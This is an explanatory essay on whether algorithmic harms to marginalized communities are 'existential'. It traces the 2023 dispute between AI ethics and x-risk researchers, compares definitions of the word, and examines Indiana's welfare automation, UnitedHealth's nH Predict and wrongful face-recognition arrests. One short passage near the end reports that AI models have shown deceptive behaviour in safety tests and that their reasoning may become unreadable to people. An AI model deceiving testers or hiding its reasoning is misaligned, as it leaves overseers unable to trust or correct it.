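# Are algorithmic harms to marginalized communities already an "existential" risk for them?

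## What was said in 2023, and by whom

Algorithmic harm is the harm people suffer when an automated system makes or shapes a decision about them. For example, an insurer's software may cut off a patient's care, or a wrong face recognition match may send police to the wrong home. Many who study such harm say it falls hardest on marginalized communities, which have less power and protection because of poverty, race, disability, migration status or a similar cause. In 2023 a few prominent people began to call this harm "existential". Other researchers were using the same word for the possible end of humanity, and the two uses came into public conflict.

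The loudest exchanges of 2023 were between two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety, though some researchers belong to both. People in AI ethics study whom AI systems already in use disadvantage. *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that commercial software for classifying faces by gender made most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women. People in AI safety try to keep AI systems, especially future and more capable ones, under human control. Many of them work on existential risk, or x-risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

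### The pause letter and its critics

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They warned of machine-made propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might one day replace people, and asked whether anyone should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The word "existential" appears only in the notes, in the titles of two academic works.

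The first of those notes opens with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper by the linguist Emily Bender with Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The letter's drafters cited it as evidence that AI poses profound risks to society and humanity, but its subject was different. Gebru explained on the podcast *Reimagining the Internet* that she and her co-authors had worried about the environmental harm from ever larger language models, which falls on people who seldom benefit from them. She said they had also worried about training on uncurated web text, in which dominant views crowd out the rest.

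The four authors answered the letter on 31 March with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on the site of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after her time at Google. They called the harms of AI "real and present" and attributed them to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. Fox Business quotes them agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they objected to its framing. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, they called the institute behind the letter longtermist, a label for people who give the far future great weight in present choices, and said it was dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

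In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring the harm that AI already does "a privilege that some of us don't have". The same report quotes Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the letter also cited and who also objected to it. Her research dealt with how present-day AI could worsen climate change and the danger of nuclear war. She complained that very important "non-existential risks" get too little attention. So at least one critic of the letter wanted more concern about present harms but reserved the word "existential" for larger catastrophes.

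Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. The letter partly reflects that view, since it also asked for audits and for liability when AI causes harm. The pause itself would have done little for people already being hurt by existing systems. The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it did not seek to stop the use of systems already on the market.

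### Hinton's sentence and Whittaker's answer

Five weeks later Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural network research, left Google to warn freely about AI. In a television interview on 2 May, Jake Tapper raised the case of Gebru, whom Google had forced out in 2020, and asked whether Hinton wished he had stood behind such whistleblowers. According to the rush transcript from CNN (2023), Hinton first said that theirs were "rather different concerns from mine" and added that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. He then made the remark that drew the anger, saying that "their concerns aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

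Hinton's answer sounds harsher in shortened versions. Gebru later recalled him calling her concerns "minuscule", a word absent from the transcript. In the full sentence, he compared her concerns with an AI takeover, which he described moments later as an "existential threat" that puts everyone in the same boat. He meant a threat to humanity as a whole, and by that measure biased software does rank below the end of human control. He did not say how bad it is by any other measure. But Tapper had asked him about support for colleagues who lost their jobs, and on that his answer was cold. Fortune (2023) reported the next day that Mitchell was upset with Hinton for not speaking out during his decade at Google, especially after Gebru's removal. Mitchell had a personal stake, since she had started the company's Ethical AI team and hired Gebru to lead it with her, as she later told the US Senate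 (Mitchell, 2024).

The most quoted reply came from Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. She too had left Google, in 2019, after organizing staff against a military drone contract. She says the company pushed her out, while Google says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called it "stunning" that anyone could deny that current harms to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers are existential. She took Hinton to be saying, "Those aren't existential to me." She also suggested that a rich investor in AI start-ups would notice an existential threat only when superintelligent machines threatened men like him. Hinton did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

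The charge about motive is a guess at what Hinton meant, and nothing in the transcript supports it. Whittaker made a better argument in an interview with Slate, which Belshaw quotes at length in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She argued that these systems already put many people with little power at risk, so anyone who reserves urgent concern for dangers that reach everybody is waiting until the most privileged person in the world is in danger too, and treating the threats to others as unimportant until then. This is a good objection to setting the threshold for urgency that high. It is weaker as an explanation of why people fear extinction, because extinction would also kill every low-wage worker Whittaker has in mind. Her factual claim is also looser than the famous retort. She told Slate that the existence of marginalized people is "threatened or otherwise shaped and harmed", which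 includes effects that don't threaten their existence.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories that day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign.

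The sentence does not mention harm already under way. In the press release, however, the organizers wrote that the world must deal with the damage people already feel from AI, and their director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks. Newspapers printed the sentence. Mitchell responded to it by saying that some subpopulations are being harmed now, much the same point she had made about the pause letter in March.

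Bender responded in Scientific American with Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research. They listed wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and argued that these are the real threat of AI, while its power to wipe out humanity is imaginary. Whittaker had applied the word "existential" to people on the margins, whereas Bender and Hanna wanted to drop the subject of existential risk altogether. In testimony to Congress, Bender warned against "fantasy scenarios" and described existential risk as the idea that AI might become sentient and turn on people. That description misses the case Hinton had made on CNN about systems that are better than people at manipulation and at getting around restrictions, since neither ability depends on sentience.

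### Harris in London

The word reached the highest level of government on 1 November 2023, when Kamala Harris, then US vice president, spoke at the American embassy in London. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, was hosting a summit on AI safety that she would attend the following day. The White House transcript has Harris beginning with the usual meaning. AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, she said, bear the name of existential threats because they could endanger the existence of humanity. She then turned to threats that already cause harm and that to many people "also feel existential", and gave four examples, each as a question:

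- A faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his healthcare plan. Is that not existential for him?
- An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs. Is that not existential for her?
- Biased facial recognition leads to the wrongful imprisonment of a young father. Is that not existential for his family?
- A flood of AI-enabled disinformation leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction. Is that not existential for democracy?

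Harris was careful to say that the threats "feel" existential, which describes people's experience, and she left the audience to answer her questions. Two of her examples concern one person and a third concerns a household, so in these she uses the word in an individual sense, to mean a threat to someone's life or livelihood. The fourth concerns a form of government. None describes a marginalized community in danger of disappearing, although the third implies racial bias.

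Harris concluded from these examples that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable populations. A government can adopt that definition without settling what "existential" means. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London* (2023), Jacobs and Senator Edward Markey welcomed the "inclusive definition of AI safety" and Harris's defence of civil rights and privacy, but did not address the word "existential". They were hardly neutral, since they had written to Harris the day before to urge attention to civil rights.

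In *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI*, a mocking report for the Spectator, Colwell objected that people lose health cover by mistake, go to prison wrongly and fall for disinformation without AI. He also thought Harris had retreated to the language of civil rights, where she was comfortable, when the issue might be a technology that kills everyone. His first objection doesn't affect whether these harms can be called "existential", since losing one's care is just as grave when a clerk makes the error. It does affect how much of the harm to blame on AI. If human officials did the same damage at the same rate before, the automated system has only changed how the harm happens, and only evidence from actual cases can show whether it has made things worse.

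### Gebru's own position

Gebru's own statements from 2023 do not contain Whittaker's claim, although it is easy to credit her with it because Hinton's remark was about her and Whittaker defended her. Gebru speaks of "present-day" harms and dangers, and uses "existential risk" only for what her opponents discuss. On Reimagining the Internet, she predicted that if the most privileged people build AI, they will go on talking about "existential risks and some abstract thing about impending doom", and that people who have lived with the harms would build something else.

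Gebru rejects the vocabulary of existential risk as her opponents use it, and she does not try to claim the word "existential" for her own side. The clearest sign is how she described Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's outputs, in a public conversation with the philosopher Émile Torres, transcribed as Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Retelling a Wall Street Journal report, she said that five months of this work left one man in such a mental state that he lost his family. She called this "actual present-day harm", where Whittaker or Harris might well have called it existential for him.

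One of her reasons is political. She argues that talk of extinction distracts legislators from labour, data and deceptive marketing, which existing regulators could police. Her other reason is a critique of where the talk comes from. Gebru and Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they regard as one overlapping bundle: transhumanism (enhancing human beings through technology), extropianism (an early organized form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation of runaway machine self-improvement), cosmism (re-engineering the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

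Torres explained how this bundle makes present suffering look small. Some longtermists estimate that 10^58 people could live in the future, while about 1.3 billion people live in multidimensional poverty now. If every life counts equally and the aim is to benefit as many people as possible, today's poor make up roughly one part in 10^49 of the total, and nearly all moral weight falls on securing the future. On this view, even the Second World War is minor. Torres called such disasters "sub existential", so they too kept the humanity-wide meaning of "existential" while attacking the priorities built on it.

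The follow-up paper, published in First Monday in 2024, is harsher. Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They find racism, ableism and class prejudice still widespread among the people building it, and they urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which safety protocols are possible. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything. Even if the history is right, it can only show why some people came to fear extinction, not whether the fear is sound. The label also fits some signatories better than others. Gebru herself said that Hinton and Bengio came from outside the TESCREAL bundle, and she attributed their change of mind to the people around them.

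### The parties in 2025 and 2026

On its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, still online in November 2025, Gebru's institute, DAIR, repeats the charge that AGI's promoters use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that the promise of imminent AGI skews debates about those effects. During the 2025 dispute over President Trump's AI Action Plan, its co-director Sarah Myers West complained of lower wages, environmental damage and worse community health in remarks the institute posted.

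Hinton still warns about AI, and he now shares some of his critics' worries. TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever* reports him saying that big companies put short-term profit ahead of safety.

The Future of Life Institute has moved from calling for a pause to calling for a ban. Its Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025, which has more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 also warns of power concentrated in "unaccountable institutions", a complaint that Gebru and Whittaker were making in 2023. The institute's summary of the declaration refers to humanity and to communities in general, and does not single out any group as more exposed than another.

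## What "existential" means, and for whom

### The definition in x-risk research

Harris used "existential" in its everyday sense of "to do with existence" when she asked whether losing a health plan is not existential for the man who loses it. X-risk researchers had given the word a much narrower meaning two decades earlier. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half covers disasters with survivors, so a permanent worldwide tyranny would qualify even if nobody died.

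Later definitions keep both parts. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), described existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). Ord explains that he does not mean to exclude animals, the environment or any successors to our species. He names humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that can act on moral reasons.

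The details of the definition are still in dispute. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses whether it should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value (the value of each possible future weighted by its probability). The choice matters for a disaster from which humanity could recover but probably would not. It doesn't affect the 2023 dispute, because both versions concern the future of humanity as a whole.

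Bostrom reached his definition by sorting risks on two scales. Scope is the size of the group at risk, from one person to all of humanity. Intensity is how badly the outcome affects each of them. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm kills its targets or cripples them for good, so that they can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. Bostrom's grid has an example in each cell:

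| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of one's car | Death in a road accident |
| Local | A national economic slump | Genocide |
| Global | Damage to the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |

Bostrom reserves "existential" for the cell marked X, but he also classes some harms to individuals and groups as terminal. For one person, these include death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. For a group, they include permanent enslavement and genocide, which he says annihilated several Indian nations. He adds that a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be endurable for humanity but could still be terminal for the ethnic groups it persecuted.

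In the 2023 dispute, Whittaker and Harris applied the word "existential" to higher cells in the grid's terminal column, while x-risk researchers reserve it for the bottom cell. Both sides can accept the same facts. However, some of Harris's examples may not belong in the terminal column. A cancelled health plan is terminal if the man dies or suffers lasting damage without care, but endurable if a relative gets it restored in time.

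The case for giving the bottom cell its own name owes much to Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. With a population of 8 billion, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people and the second only 80 million more, but 80 million survivors could rebuild. Parfit noted that civilization began only a few thousand years ago and that the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years. Extinction would therefore cut off nearly all of the history people might have had.

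This argument depends on future generations. Someone who counts only harm to people who exist, or will exist anyway, will not accept that the last 80 million deaths matter more than the first 7.9 billion. Such a person could accept Bostrom's more practical reason. People have learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents by trial and error, and that method fails when the first error is irreversible.

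### The older political use

Scholars of international relations were writing about existential threats before Bostrom's paper. The best-known account is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that someone, usually a person with authority, first declares that a "referent object" faces an existential threat. The referent object is something with a legitimate claim to survive, most often a state, but sometimes a nation, a religious community, an industry or even a local species. If the relevant audience accepts the declaration, the government can justify emergency measures outside the normal rules. The Copenhagen School calls this process securitization.

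In this tradition, an existential threat is always a threat to something in particular, so calling AI "existential" is incomplete without saying for whom. Whittaker's retort that some harms are existential for people other than Hinton therefore fits ordinary political usage, which is older than Bostrom's.

Even so, the tradition gives her less support than one might expect. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) holds that a state survives as long as it keeps its sovereignty and a society as long as it keeps its identity, and it denies that there is any concept of "individual security". *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (Buzan and Wæver 2009) explains that the theory had concentrated on states and other collectives because such groups easily cast each other as threats, while claims about single persons or the whole world have trouble finding an audience. By this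 standard, Harris's elderly man and Bostrom's humankind are both unusual referent objects. The standard case would be a particular people in danger of ceasing to exist, which Harris's list does not include.

It can be hard to say when a collective has ceased to exist. *Existential Threat as a Casus Belli* argues that nobody can speak unambiguously of the death of a state, and that a supposed threat to a state's existence is therefore no reason to go to war. It is even harder to say when a community without a government or borders has ceased to exist. Dandrifosse, in *The Societal Sector*, summarizes the 1998 book's categories of threat to collective identity: migration, the influence of neighbouring cultures, and struggles over integration or secession. Majorities can use this language as readily as minorities. Wæver warned that neo-Nazis might say they were only defending their society's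 security against immigrants.

### Buolamwini's x-risk

Joy Buolamwini, whose *Gender Shades* study tested commercial face software, went further than Whittaker or Harris and redefined the technical term. When IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked her about superintelligent AI as an existential risk to the species, she answered that the x-risk she worries about is "the x-risk of being excoded". In her book *Unmasking AI* (2023), the excoded are the people whom AI systems harm or put at risk. In *AI Horizons Ethics Risks and the Road Ahead*, a recorded conversation, she described them as people who stand to be "exploited, extorted, even exterminated", and pointed to AI systems that select military targets with known civilian casualties.

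Buolamwini also argues that AI can "kill us slowly". She draws on the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who introduced the term "structural violence" in 1969 for harm done when institutions keep people from meeting their basic needs. Galtung's test was whether the harm was avoidable. He counted a death from tuberculosis today as violence because the disease can be treated, but not a death in the eighteenth century, when no cure existed. Buolamwini applies the idea to software that denies people health care, housing or work. Such denials can kill without anyone using direct force, and the people responsible may never learn of the death.

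Like Ord, Galtung measures harm against what might have been, but his standard is what people could have had with the resources of their time rather than what humanity could have become. His idea gives Buolamwini good grounds for treating a death from denied care as seriously as a death from a weapon.

But the category of the excoded is much wider than that argument covers. The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023) applies the term to men falsely arrested after face recognition errors and, potentially, to any traveller whose face an airport scanner fails to recognize. It includes the line "We can all be excoded." Under this definition, a missed flight and a death from lack of treatment both count as x-risk, and Bostrom's two scales, the number of people affected and whether they can recover, no longer apply.

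### One invented community

"Existential" has at least three meanings here. In the individual sense, it describes a threat to one person's life or means of living. In the group sense, it describes a threat to a particular community's survival as a community. The humanity-wide sense is the one Bostrom and Ord define.

A hypothetical community of 20,000 people has its own language and customs, and many of its members live on public benefits. A new automated system wrongly stops payments to hundreds of households, and over two years this contributes to 50 deaths. The system was an existential threat, in the individual sense, to those 50 people and to neighbours who lost their food or medicine money and only just survived. The word "contributes" leaves open how many of the 50 would have died anyway, which is a question for evidence.

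The community has lost one member in 400. It still has its language, its schools and its next generation, so the group sense does not apply. That sense might apply if the 50 dead were the last fluent speakers, because their deaths could end a language that the 19,950 survivors would be unable to restore.

If all 20,000 members of the community die, the harm is existential in the individual sense for each of them and in the group sense for the community. But the community can also end without any deaths. The stopped payments might force families to move to a dozen distant cities, where their children grow up speaking other languages. The community would then be gone, although some of its members may be better off. In Bostrom's grid, killing the community is clearly a local terminal harm. Dispersing it is one too if the members can never again live the life they wanted to live together.

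The harm is not existential in the humanity-wide sense in either version. The community is about one in 400,000 of the people alive, and the rest of humanity could carry on if it ended. Such harms could become existential in that sense only if they spread or combined until whole societies collapsed, a possibility the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has raised.

Parfit's comparison also works on this small scale. If a disaster killed 99% of the community, the 200 survivors might keep its language and customs alive and pass them on, but if it killed everyone, no later generation would inherit them. X-risk researchers set extinction apart from other disasters because it is irreversible and future generations are lost. The same reasons set the end of a people apart from an equal number of deaths scattered across the world. The researchers' own reasoning therefore gives good support for using "existential"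 in the group sense. It gives weaker support for the individual sense, since a person's death is irreversible but usually leaves their community and its future in place.

People also use "existential" more loosely, for something that "feels" existential. *Meaning of security* points out that the Oxford English Dictionary defines security as "being or feeling secure", and a person can have one without the other. A woman in the invented community may open a letter stopping her benefits and fear for her life, then win her appeal within a week. Her fear is real and counts as a harm, but it does not show that her life was in danger. Sometimes "existential" means little more than "very serious". The Center for Humane Technology's *Why AI Bias Is Existential with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* uses the word in its title, but its summary says only that bias poses risks to marginalized people.

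### Should the word stay reserved?

Some critics suspect that reserving "existential" for threats to humanity as a whole reflects a view of whose existence counts. They can point to Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst past catastrophes, including both world wars, smallpox and AIDS, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In a more careful criticism, *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) argue that treating "humanity" as one object to protect hides how unequally people face and produce extreme risks. They argue that it also ignores a history in which some peoples regarded others as "savages" and did not count them as human. They fear that a global security elite could pursue its own interests in humanity's name.

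The definition does not give one person's existence more weight than another's, and Bostrom says outright that an endurable disaster may still be horrible. Its weak point is the word "potential", because someone has to decide which futures would fulfil it. A prosperous and lasting civilization from which hundreds of small peoples had vanished might well qualify, and members of those peoples would have reason to object. Their objection is a fair challenge to whoever applies the definition, but it does not show that Bostrom wrote it to exclude anyone.

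Defenders of the reserved meaning say that a wider one would lose a distinction people need. Wæver made the same complaint about "security", partly against Galtung, who with Jan Øberg had tied it to survival, development, freedom and identity. He objected that if any threat to a person's needs is a security problem, the concept covers everything and loses its content. Buolamwini's "x-risk" is open to the same objection, because if it includes a failed face scan, people who plan for extinction will need another term.

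Speakers can avoid most of the confusion by naming who is under threat. Calling a dam "an existential threat to the village," for example, doesn't suggest human extinction. Confusion is more likely when "existential risk" or "x-risk" is used alone, because both have had a technical meaning since Bostrom's paper.

The word "existential" matters because it can give a risk priority. Critical Legal Thinking observes that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks, yet governments have used terrorism, not traffic, to justify suspending civil rights. The speaker's standing also matters. Lene Hansen, who works in the Copenhagen tradition, objected that its focus on powerful speakers may silence the women who are most exposed to danger. Marginalized communities have a similar difficulty, and Whittaker and Harris used their prominence to speak on their behalf.

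Emergency measures would nevertheless be an odd remedy for many algorithmic harms. People harmed by a government's automated system, such as a benefits system, need the normal rules to work. They need notice of a decision, reasons for it, and an appeal to an official who can reverse it, rather than a state that steps outside those rules. Wæver's warning that the security label gives the state more power applies especially to them.

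A common reply to the critics is that marginalized people are part of the humanity at risk, so preventing extinction protects them too. This is true, and they may have even more at stake in catastrophes that leave survivors. If a small group used AI to rule permanently, people who already lacked power would probably fare worst. But someone whose home care stops this month has an interest in avoiding both harms, and protecting her from one does not protect her from the other.

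### Real and hypothetical harms

In *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini argues that AI systems with demonstrated harms are more dangerous than hypothetical ones because they are real. Calling something an existential risk requires little evidence. Bostrom counts the first atomic explosion as one because some scientists feared it might ignite the atmosphere, though this later proved physically impossible. For him, a risk exists whenever the best current estimate gives a bad outcome some probability. Hobson and Corry separate a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be uncertain and far off. A wrongful benefits cut is neither, since the harm has already happened.

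AI takeover is still hypothetical in late 2026, but AI models have already shown deceptive behaviour in safety tests, and such behaviour could lead to a takeover. Researchers also worry that models may come to reason in ways people cannot read, which would make deception harder to catch. Deception in a test is far from a takeover, but it gives concern about one some basis in observation.

The fact that present harms are real also doesn't fully support Buolamwini's argument. Governments stockpile vaccines against pandemics that have not begun, and people don't take this to mean that today's patients don't matter. Present harms have known victims and often known remedies, which is a strong reason to act on them at once. A possible extinction deserves attention because of its size, even at a modest probability. A harm can also be real without being existential, as with the 50 deaths in the invented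 community, which the community would survive.

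## What the documented cases show

### Indiana's welfare system

In 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, hired IBM to handle applications for food stamps, cash aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Until then a local caseworker had guided each family through the process. Under the new system people applied online or by phone and faxed in their documents, and call-centre workers took tasks from a computerized queue without following any case from start to finish. The state kept the final decision on eligibility. Staff often treated a missing page or a missed call as a refusal to cooperate, which was enough to end someone's benefits. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) reports a backlog of about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost documents by early 2009.

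The political scientist Virginia Eubanks made Omega Young's case widely known, and she recounts it in an NPR interview about her book *Automating Inequality*. In autumn 2008 Young missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid because she was in hospital with ovarian cancer. She phoned to explain, but lost her benefits for "failure to cooperate". She could no longer afford her medication or rent, and she lost her food stamps and free transport to medical appointments. She died on 1 March 2009, and her appeal succeeded the next day.

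Indiana gave a very similar account when it later sued IBM. Its complaint described a woman with terminal cancer who missed an interview while in hospital and lost first Medicaid and then food stamps. The state wanted to blame IBM, but it had no reason to invent a case that embarrassed its own welfare agency.

Young was already dying, so nobody can say that the cut killed her. It may have shortened her life, and it took away what she lived on, so "existential" fits in the individual sense. Eubanks describes a clearer danger to life in *Want to Cut Welfare?*, published in The Nation. Christina King, a diabetic mother of three, lost Medicaid, could not afford insulin for seven months and spent two days in intensive care. Eubanks does not use the word "existential" in the interview or the article. She calls such systems an "empathy override" and, in a talk reported by Harvard Law School, a "digital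 poorhouse".

Eubanks also gives a total of one million denials in the first three years, 54% more than in the three years before. The Nation reported that a million residents lost or were refused benefits, which is a stronger claim because one person can be denied several times. The percentage implies about 650,000 denials in the earlier period, an increase of roughly 350,000. Some of that increase may be due to the recession, which led more people to apply.

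IBM's system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties, in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008, before its failures halted the expansion. To separate its effect from the recession's, the economists Wu and Meyer used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared those counties with the ones that kept their caseworkers, leaving out the two most populous. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 people on food stamps. A year later, the recession has raised the number to 1,100 in the counties with caseworkers, but it has fallen to 935 in the automated ones. The estimated effect is the gap between 935 and 1,100, a loss of 15%. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and their food stamp enrolment had moved together for 18 years.

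Estimates from records of nearly 3 million recipients put the fall in enrollment after one year at 15% for food stamps, 24% for cash aid and 4% for Medicaid. Cash aid fell the most, mainly because its recipients had to prove their eligibility most often. People who dropped off food stamps in the automated counties were poorer and more often disabled than those who dropped off elsewhere. Among new applicants, however, the system mostly deterred people who were less in need.

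This is strong evidence that automation caused people to lose benefits, but it measures enrolment rather than deaths. People who left the rolls may have found work, relied on relatives or gone without. To count deaths, a researcher would have to link the same records to death certificates and compare the counties again. There is reason to expect some deaths, because Sarah Miller, Norman Johnson and Laura Wherry found in *Medicaid and Mortality* (2021) that expanding Medicaid lowered the death rate among poor adults in late middle age. In Indiana, however, the effect on Medicaid enrolment was the smallest of the three and the least certain statistically. It was also the most lasting, with enrolment in the automated counties still 2% lower four years after the state abandoned the system.

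### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Harris's example of the elderly man who loses his healthcare plan closely resembles a lawsuit filed in federal court in Minnesota later the same month. The lawsuit concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health cover, mostly to older people. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth has a tool, nH Predict, that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It does this by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million other patients.

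The lead plaintiff in the UnitedHealth lawsuit is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to Potter (2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*), the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter is a prominent critic of the insurance industry, but even by his account Lokken still received care after the insurer stopped paying, so his death is weak evidence that the denial threatened his life. A patient without savings would have been in much greater danger.

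In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that the company let the tool overrule doctors and disciplined employees who strayed from its predictions. They also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, which is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, not the share of all predictions that were wrong. They plead this figure "upon information and belief", meaning they have not yet proved it. They add that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but their source is a study of a different kind of insurance. For Medicare Advantage, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that 11.5% of denials were appealed and that insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those.

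UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. Its health services arm, Optum, told Becker's that the tool guides families and care providers and does not make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). No court has decided who is right. On 9 March 2026, magistrate judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and why it was developed, but left the question of whether the tool decides coverage for later (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The surviving claims are about contracts, since the insurer had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and Elkins expects it to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling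 Order*, 2026).

Official investigators have found that insurers wrongly refuse a good deal of care. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth handled these requests. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, looked at requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. It found that patients and their care providers appealed 18% of refusals and that insurers reversed 95% of those.

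These figures put limits on the real error rate. Out of 1,000 refusals, people appealed 180 and insurers reversed 171, so at least 17% were wrong by the insurers' own later judgement. If all 820 unchallenged refusals were also wrong, the error rate would be 99%. The real rate is probably well inside that range, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

But the inspector general did not attribute the refusals to an algorithm. UnitedHealthcare says that nH Predict is not used to decide admissions, and the insurers told the Senate investigators that only human reviewers could issue final denials. The investigators documented ways reviewers may have felt pressure to follow the algorithm. In July 2026 two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare which predictive tools it uses and how it keeps them from influencing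 clinicians. The record so far shows that older patients lost care they were entitled to, which is existential in the individual sense for anyone who could not recover without it. It does not show how many such patients there were, or how many of them lost care because of nH Predict.

### Arrests after face recognition matches

The link between software and harm is easier to trace in wrongful arrests. Police take an image of a face from a security camera, and software searches a database for the photographs most like it. The closest match may be a different person who looks similar, so many police departments treat a match as a lead to check and not as an identification.

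Fortune (2023) counted at least five Black plaintiffs who had sued over such arrests, including a woman who was eight months pregnant when police accused her of a carjacking. By June 2026, 15 people in the United States were known to have been wrongfully arrested in this way, according to ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The fifteenth, a commercial crabber named Robert Dillon, spent a night in jail over a crime in a city he had never visited.

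Harris spoke of a young father in prison. The known cases mostly involve arrest and detention before trial, though some of the detentions have been long. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) describes how US Marshals arrested a Tennessee woman named Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. Her complaint, summarized in McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026), accuses police in North Dakota of relying on the match without other evidence. Someone jailed for six months can lose a job or a home, and even a short detention may have the same effect. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* describes a Ms Williams who lost her job because of her arrest and was still recovering five years later. Her case fits the individual sense of "existential" because she lost her livelihood.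 Dillon's night in jail was frightening and unjust, but on the known facts it did not threaten his life or livelihood.

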